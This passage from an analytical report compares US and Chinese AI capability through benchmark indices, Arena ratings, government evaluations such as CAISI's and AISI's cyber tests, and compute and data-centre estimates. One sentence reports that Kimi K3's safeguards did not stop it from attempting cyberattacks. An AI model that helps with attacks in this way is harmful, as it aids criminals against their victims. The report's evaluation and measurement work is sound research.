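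Epoch AI's latest average for the two countries stops at the end of 2025, but its scores based on data from 1 September 2026 allow a newer calculation of the gap. The best Chinese model in that set, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out on 16 July and scored 157.3. The first American model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, released 4.4 months earlier, on 5 March. The points method happens to give the same result. The best American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, and the 5.2-point difference converts to 4.4 months.

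| Models compared | Method | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking (July 2025) | Dates | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Points | 6.4 |
| o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Dates | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Points | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Points | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro and Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Dates | 4.4 |
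| GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Dates, with one-point tolerance | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro and Kimi K3, still China's best (1 September 2026) | Dates | 5.9 |

The 4.4-month gap was measured on the day of a strong Chinese release, when the gap is at a low point, so comparing it with the earlier average of seven months does not show that China is catching up. By the same strict rule, the gap was 3.3 months a year earlier, on the day Qwen3-235B-Thinking was released. The uncertainty is also too large to show a change of this size. Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, the first American model to match it would be GPT-5.2 Pro, and the gap would be 7.1 months. If it were at the top, the first match would be GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap would be 2.8 months. This set of scores does not include Claude Fable 5.2 or Kimi K3.1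 Pro.

Old scores also change as new results come in and the method improves. Between the two sets of data, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5 and GPT-5.2 from 152.0 to 153.3, which cut the gap between them from 6.4 months to 5.9. Gemini 3 Pro went from two points ahead of GPT-5.2 to slightly behind it. These corrections are small and legitimate, but two governments that relied on the index would want dated editions and an agreed rule for revisions.

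### Open and closed models

Epoch AI also publishes the gap between open-weight and closed models, which readers can easily confuse with the national gap. It reports that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

An 8-point gap at 14 points a year would be a lag of nearly seven months. The reported lag is shorter because Epoch AI uses a lenient definition of catching up. It randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and refits the index each time, then counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of these refits. If the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Under the lenient rule, noisier data would shorten the reported lag even if nothing else had changed.

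The open–closed gap is a reasonable proxy for the national gap only when the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. That is mostly true now, with exceptions such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which is Chinese but closed. For the period from January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* put the average lag of open models at three months, whereas Epoch AI's own estimate of the national gap averaged about seven months. Part of the difference is due to the more lenient rule, but Meta's Llama models, which are American, were also ahead of the Chinese open models for part of that time.

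### Exhausted benchmarks

A benchmark is exhausted, or saturated, when the best models score close to the maximum. The formula shows why a saturated benchmark stops being useful. In Epoch AI's example, models with an ECI of 145 and 150 would score 48% and 72% on ARC-AGI, a difference that is easy to detect. Models at 165 and 170 would score about 98% and 99%. That difference could easily be noise, and mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can prevent any model from scoring that high.

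Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls the index "saturation-proof", because harder benchmarks can still distinguish models that score near the top on easier ones. This works only as long as someone keeps producing harder tests and running both countries' models on them. Most models score near zero on new benchmarks, which leaves little data for estimating how hard those benchmarks are, and Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates their difficulty.

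The index is therefore least certain for the highest-scoring models, which matter most in a national comparison. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, twice the width of o3's. Some of that width comes from the model's distance from GPT-5, which has no interval by definition, but the uncertainty affects comparisons between frontier models whatever its source.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had similar trouble with a different measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could do more than 80% of METR's tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours but could not rule out 60 hours, because the model failed too few of the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that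 the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these are slow and expensive to score, and the scores depend on who is judging. That would be a serious problem for an indicator that the US and Chinese governments both have to trust.

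Measurement errors seem to affect trends less than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect American and Chinese models alike, so it would largely cancel out when the gap between them is measured in months. This is a good reason to base a shared indicator on relative positions and to be wary of claims about absolute capability.

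### Unrepresentative tasks and training for the test

Even a perfect fit would describe only what the benchmarks test. Ho and colleagues say that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only a small part of economically useful work. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber score. A government could therefore learn very little from the general index about a rival's ability to use AI in cyberattacks.

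AI models also improve fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check automatically, because those tasks are easier to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up as much.

Some evidence suggests that test results differ greatly from performance in real work. Ho and colleagues found that their scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well, and by their formula a lead of 7.4 ECI points corresponds to tasks about three times as long. But *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons derived this way with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison covers only American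 companies, so it doesn't show whether the gap between countries is larger or smaller in real work than on tests.

A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models do better than predicted. If American and Chinese developers specialised in different things, the measured gap would depend on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, because their fit uses average scores instead of results on individual questions. A different list of benchmarks, such as the one behind CAISI's index, can therefore produce a different gap.

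Training aimed at the tests probably makes China look closer to the United States than it is. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the same bias would affect the national comparison. This can happen without cheating, which is a separate problem, because a company that chooses its training data by watching public scores will get models that do better on public tests than on other tasks.

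The index also misses unreleased models, because it covers only models with enough public results and leading closed developers do not always release their best ones. This is another reason Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too small. For governments, this may be the more worrying omission, because a suspicious rival will imagine that hidden models exist.

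The index would also be an unreliable way to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% of the time in the worst conditions. They recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate further, but a government that already feared a rival's breakthrough might act before investigating.

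## Why published estimates of the US–China gap disagree

In 2026, published estimates put Chinese AI anywhere from almost level with American AI to about eight months behind. The estimates differ mainly because they use different tests and units. The gap itself also varies by skill, but that explains only part of the spread.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the gap at 2.7% in March and called it "effectively closed". In May CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a newer Chinese model to an American one from six months earlier, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyberattack skills. By October Bloomberg Intelligence had the gap at about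 3%, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). China Daily reported what appears to be the same figure that week. In late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

| Date (2026) | Source | Chinese model | Compared with | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
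| March | Stanford HAI | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Arena (votes on answers) | 2.7% |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Earlier closed models | Cyber tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| July | UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Average of leading American models | ExploitBench | 32% against 76% |
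| October | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Anthropic's best model | LiveBench | About 3% |
| December | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | Its own revised index | 47 points against 65 |

### What the percentages mean

Stanford's figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A rating system borrowed from chess turns the votes into scores. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview scored 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

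The chess formula converts a difference of *d* points into the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

expected win rate = 1 / [1 + 10^(−*d*/400)]

With a 39-point lead, the American model would win about 56 of every 100 comparisons by voters, rather than the 50 expected if the two models were evenly matched.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so Arena could add any number to every rating, or subtract it, without changing a single prediction. The percentage gap, however, would change a great deal:

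| Change to every rating | American model | Chinese model | Percentage gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |
| Add 10,000 | 11,503 | 11,464 | 0.3% | 56% |

The 2.7% therefore depends on where Arena set the zero point of its scale. Even a large lead looks small as a percentage on this scale. In May 2023, GPT-4 was 174 points ahead of the best open-weight model, a lead that Stanford HAI reports as 15.2%, but voters would have preferred GPT-4 in about 73% of comparisons.

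A lead in Arena points can also be converted into months. The best American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, a 39-point lead equals about five months. A rate based on two readings is uncertain, but this estimate suggests that Stanford's "closed" gap and CAISI's eight-month gap are much closer than they look.

Arena also measures which answers people prefer, which isn't the same as what a model can do. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to Arena.

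Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage has a different weakness. It is based on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores models on questions, puzzles and tasks. LiveBench's zero is not arbitrary, but its scores are capped at 100, so the gap can correctly be reported as a percentage of either points earned or points lost. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's model earned about 3% fewer points. It also lost 14% more points, 18.9 against 16.6.

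Score differences also shrink as models approach a benchmark's maximum score. Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap fell from 15% early in 2026 to 9% in May, 6% in June (The Next Web, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*), and 3% after DeepSeek's September release. Chinese models probably caught up somewhat over those months, but this effect would make any catching up look faster than it was.

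A harder test gives a much larger percentage gap. On Artificial Analysis's revised index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, which is 28% below Claude Fable 5.2's 65. That gap is about ten times the one Bloomberg Intelligence reported two months earlier. Both countries had released new models in between, but no plausible change in capability would explain most of the difference.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

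CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields. The cyber test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 hard hacking puzzles. In the two software engineering tests, a model must fix real bugs in published code (SWE-Bench Verified) and rewrite a program in another programming language (PortBench). FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond contain expert-level science questions, ARC-AGI-2 measures abstract reasoning, and the other three are based on school mathematics competitions.

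Two of the nine were held-out tests. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which a few outside parties may have seen.

| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from some of the tasks) |
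| SWE-Bench Verified | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Yes | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Overall rating** | | **1,260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **749 ± 46** | **800 ± 28** |

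CAISI calculated the overall ratings with a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch AI's:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*))]

Here *θ* is the model's capability and *δ* is the difficulty of a single task. The formula has no slope parameter, so tasks differ only in difficulty. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older. It weighted fields equally, and benchmarks equally within each field.

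CAISI reports capability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds are about 14 times higher. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. Arena's scale looks similar, but it measures success at winning votes rather than solving tasks.

To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model at V4 Pro's level and found GPT-5, which was about eight months older. According to DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older.

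To treat DeepSeek's model fairly, CAISI used the settings DeepSeek recommended and gave every model the same limits on computing effort. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out faults in its own set-up.

### A competitor as examiner

The Chinese government could still object that CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, is a competitor that both chose and scored the tests. According to the descriptions in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI developed five of the nine benchmarks, and OpenAI, whose models were in the comparison, developed two more. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench. A Chinese institute that chose its own tests might well find a smaller gap, as DeepSeek did.

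The main defence is that developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it knew the results. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI neither wrote nor keeps, so CAISI's finding doesn't depend on its secret test. There is also little sign that OpenAI's models had an advantage on OpenAI's tests, where V4 Pro came within seven points.

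CAISI has also published results that favour DeepSeek. Its 2026 evaluation found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025, it had found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The scores do not, however, show that DeepSeek trained its model on public tests. V4 Pro did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both held-out tests, but it did just as badly on the public CTF-Archive-Diamond. GPT-5.4 mini trailed GPT-5.5 by eight points on the public software test and 37 on the held-out one, PortBench, almost the same as V4 Pro's gaps of seven and 34. The simplest explanation is that PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones, whatever country they come from.

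CAISI's estimate of the gap also depends on which fields it tests. Abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, counted for a fifth of the overall rating. The GLM-5.2 assessment in July had no abstract reasoning test. The drop in the estimated gap from eight months to six may therefore reflect the change of tests as well as a better Chinese model.

### The Kimi K3 episode

In July 2026, the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 led to both many headlines about the end of American leadership and a government report that the model was well behind. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* went further and said that America's commanding lead was gone.

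Axios suggested that the American lead might have collapsed, relying mainly on two Arena rankings. K3 ranked above Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see, and above Claude Opus 4.8 for text. Axios compared these results with CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap for DeepSeek. Much of the apparent collapse came from this change of measure, because CAISI based its estimate on tests, while Arena's rankings are based on votes. Arena's voters had already rated the best Chinese models close to American ones in March.

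Moonshot was more cautious in its announcement than the headlines were, conceding that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark quotes this concession in *Import AI 465*. He suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities, though as a co-founder of Anthropic he is a competitor. Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, thought OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was still better and cheaper than K3.

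Moonshot's choice of benchmarks probably helped its model K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviews the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cyberattacks, biology or chemistry.

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint cyber assessment. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious kind of attack, running arbitrary code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did not achieve it in any. In the simulated company network, K3 took full control in one of ten attempts, and the two best American models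 did so in six and seven.

K3's position therefore depends on the measure:

| Measure | K3's result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | Ahead of Fable 5 | None |
| Artificial Analysis index, July version | Third in the world | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |
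| ExploitBench | 32.2% against 76.2% | No official figure |

The institutes called their assessment preliminary and based it on a small set of cyber tests. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the most each model could do, which members of the public can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so some criminals may find it more useful than a stronger American model that refuses to help.

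The choice of American models also widened the gap. When CAISI ran ExploitBench two weeks earlier, GPT-5.5, from April, scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8, from May, scored 38.1%, not far above K3's 32.2%. The two rounds aren't exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the first and 24.4% in the second. Still, American scores had risen so fast that K3 seems to have been far behind the newest American models but fairly close to those from two or three months before.

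Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, posted that the report showed K3 behind the leading American models and that the United States "continues to lead in frontier AI". His conclusion was probably right, but a preliminary test of cyber skills could not establish it. McGuire said in his interview for the Council on Foreign Relations that the assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber. The institutes' written findings contain no figure in months, but a reader could estimate one from their chart of American and Chinese scores over time.

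The Decoder suggests that K3 might do worse in cyber than in other areas because of its training data. If Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers, as the White House alleges, those answers would have contained little about advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block requests about them. That is plausible for K3, but Chinese models in general don't seem to be further behind in cyber than they are overall. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall.

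### Real differences between models

DeepSeek V4 Pro offers the cleanest comparison of tests, because several organisations measured the same model within about three months:

| Tester | Tests | V4 Pro's lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | Simulated company network | More than 7 months |

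The model did not change between tests, so the spread must come from what each organisation measured and how. Some of the spread reflects real unevenness in the model's skills. AISI's short tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a weakness in a website, whereas its simulated networks require a long chain of steps. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on a simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker and slightly older model.

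Clark thinks open models lack some of the general ability that lets closed models handle unfamiliar work. AISI is more cautious, noting that it has only a few networks to test on and that a model might stall on one because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep to a long plan.

The same unevenness appears in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, it scored 89.3% against GPT-5's 89.8%. It was slightly ahead on SMT 2025, a mathematics test, but on Cybench, a hacking test, it scored 40.0% against GPT-5's 73.5%. A headline based on this report could have put the gap at under 1% or at nearly half, depending on the test.

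US and Chinese models also differ in cost, which most estimates leave out. AISI estimates that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A user could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Where failure has no penalty and success is easy to recognise, repeated attempts can make up for a weaker model. A model that succeeds once in ten tries has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven.

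Chinese models are not always cheap. McGuire points out that Moonshot charged more for K3 than Anthropic and OpenAI charged for certain versions of their flagship models. But price can matter more to commercial success than a few months' lead in capability. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) describes an August Bloomberg analysis in which American systems were still the most capable, but Chinese laboratories were increasingly winning customers on price.

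A model's score also depends on how much effort testers put into getting the best from it. CAISI used a special prompt from GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, for the mathematics tests, and without it the model's scores were 5–10% lower. That difference is larger than the whole gap in Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure. AISI did not optimise its set-up for open-weight models and says that it probably underestimated them slightly. Testers who know American models better could therefore unintentionally make the gap look wider.

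### Differences of method

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on each model's abilities. For example, AISI estimates the gap between open and closed models, which can differ from the gap between the US and China. On Arena in March 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5, trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 49 points, while Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, a closed Chinese model, trailed it by 39. Using the open–closed gap as the national gap would have made China look about a quarter further behind than it was.

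Estimates also depend on whether they look backward or forward. CAISI and AISI estimate how long ago American models were at China's present level, but a government worried about losing its lead may care more about when China will catch up. scaling01 calculated both by fitting trend lines to Epoch AI's index. Looking backward, China was about six months behind in July 2026. Looking forward, China would match Claude Mythos Preview, an American model released in April, about 11 months after its release, with a range of roughly nine to 14 months. The forward figure is less certain because it assumes that Chinese progress will continue at the same pace, and because Mythos Preview's score was an estimate.

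Estimates also differ because indexes weight tests differently. More than half of Artificial Analysis's July index came from agent tasks and short coding problems, which were among K3's strengths. This helps explain why K3 was less than two months behind on that index but more than four months behind on Epoch AI's. Neither weighting is the correct one, and a software company, for instance, would have good reason to prefer Artificial Analysis's.

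### Where the estimates agree

Every estimate of overall capability puts the United States ahead, and those that give a time put the lead at months rather than years. Stanford's Arena figures convert to a lead of about five months, in the middle of the range from Epoch AI, AISI and CAISI. Raschka's estimate of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December is at the low end. In CAISI's tests the gap was small in scientific knowledge and school mathematics and larger in hacking and the harder programming tasks. AISI tested only cyber skills and found a larger gap on long simulated attacks than on short tasks.

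Estimates disagree on whether China is catching up. This matters for race pressure because Washington has much less reason to hurry if the lag is steady at six months than if it is about to disappear. AISI found that the lag of open-weight models in cyber shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. CAISI's chart shows American models leading by roughly eight months over time. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch AI's. Ahmed thinks export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap.

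## Counting chips, data centres and training compute by country

Hardware seems a more reliable basis for a shared indicator than test results, because the measured gap between countries depends on which tests are chosen. Unlike a benchmark score, which a developer can raise by training on similar tasks, a chip count rises only when the developer gets more chips. Factories make chips in countable numbers, and the data centres that house them need generators and rows of cooling towers that are visible in satellite photographs.

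Hardware also gives earlier warning than test scores, which exist only once there is a model to test. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that builders began clearing land at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023 and that the first building was running by June 2025, so a rival watching the site would have had 20 months' notice.

Epoch AI keeps separate public databases of chip sales, computing clusters, data centres and models. Chip sales limit what a country can install, while clusters and data centres show what it has installed. A model's training compute shows how much of that capacity its developer used to train it. National comparisons can differ a great deal depending on which of these measures they use.

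### Estimating one model's training compute

The two compute estimates for Llama 2-70B came from two general formulas. The preferred one in Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses the size of the model and its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

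The other uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another.

Each formula can go wrong for DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 lists 671 billion parameters for V3, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI counts only these active parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the first formula then gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

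DeepSeek also reported about 2.66 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, whose peak speed is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the second formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 15% more than the first. However, DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but has twice the peak speed on the same chip. Using the 8-bit peak speed would double the estimate. Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 is consistent with the lower estimates.

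Few developers disclose this much, so Epoch AI labels each estimate by how far off it could be, with 90% confidence:

| Label | Could be off by a factor of | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reported the compute, or everything except utilisation |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous |
| Speculative | 31 | Second-hand reports about hardware and training time, as for GPT-4 |

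A speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP covers a range from about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly DeepSeek-V3's training compute, to 3 × 10²⁷. This seriously weakens national comparisons, because some of the leading American developers are among those that disclose least.

When there is little information about hardware or data, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits curves that relate scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses them to find the compute that would explain the new model's scores. The method works best when developers are about equally efficient. If a company had unusually good training methods, its model would score well with little compute, and the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI advises against using these estimates to study how compute relates to benchmark results. A shared indicator would also have to leave them out, because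 otherwise its compute figures would partly repeat its test scores.

### National shares of computing capacity

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found no comprehensive public count of AI computing clusters and set out to make one. They defined an AI supercomputer as a single-campus system that uses AI chips and, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. They searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for each system's chips, owner, location and starting date. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the systems they found, and China had about 15%.

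Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Their data cover about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and a single newly discovered system could noticeably change the national shares. In their data, China's share rises from about 20% in early 2019 to 40% in early 2022, then falls to 15%. They can't tell whether the rise was real or a result of missing data.

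They searched for Chinese systems separately and concluded that Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but that this had not reduced their coverage. Greater secrecy would fit China's withdrawal from the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. They also checked the national totals against other data, so the order of the countries is probably right even though most systems are missing.

The size of the American lead depends on the unit. In 16-bit operations per second, the American systems in the dataset had 4.8 times the performance of the Chinese ones. Analysts more often use H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure the totals were 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of 7.7. This is probably higher than the 16-bit ratio because many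 chips in the Chinese systems gained little speed from 8-bit arithmetic.

More recent estimates also vary. In October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at nine to one. Two weeks later, the writer Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Comparing the two countries' main chip designers gives a much larger ratio. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by their performance and estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia.

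| Date | What the estimate compares | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Known clusters, 16-bit operations per second | 4.8 |
| March 2025 | Known clusters, H100-equivalents | 7.7 |
| September 2026 | Output of Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 |
| October 2026 | National compute (Parrack) | 9 |
| November 2026 | National compute (Freedom Frequency) | About 7 |

The last two figures are round numbers from different authors, and they don't show that China caught up between October and November. The Nvidia–Huawei ratio is higher because it covers new production instead of everything installed. It is also higher because Nvidia sells to many countries, and Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's.

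Chinese official figures use yet another unit, operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic. Beijing aimed to reach 300 EFLOPS, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations a second, in 2025, according to Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*. This target can't be compared directly with the 1.9 × 10²⁰ that Pilz and colleagues counted in China, because their count is in 16-bit arithmetic, in which AI chips run much faster, and covers only a fraction of Chinese systems. The OECD's compute statistics measure something different again. Two governments that wanted to exchange compute figures would have to agree on a number format before they could compare them.

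### Estimating a data centre's capacity from satellite images

Satellite images show a data centre's cooling equipment but not its chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power at Horinger from its cooling equipment in five steps.

1. They identified the AI buildings. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The North zone has few cooling towers, so its buildings probably don't hold AI servers, which can draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones. This left four finished buildings in the West and South zones.
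2. They estimated the power these buildings could support. The type, size and number of cooling units determine how much heat a building can get rid of, and nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The answer for all four was 286 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. Epoch AI then allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district, which brings the total to 216 MW.
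3. They worked out which buildings were running. Images showed water vapour above a cooling tower, cars parked outside and coloured blurs on the cooling fans, a sign that the fans were turning. Three buildings, with 170 MW between them, were in use. For the fourth, a local government notice from September 2026 recorded a completion filing, and Epoch AI expected it to start running in December.
4. They filled the buildings with chips on paper. From estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, they arrived at 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
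5. They converted the chips into a common unit. A 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

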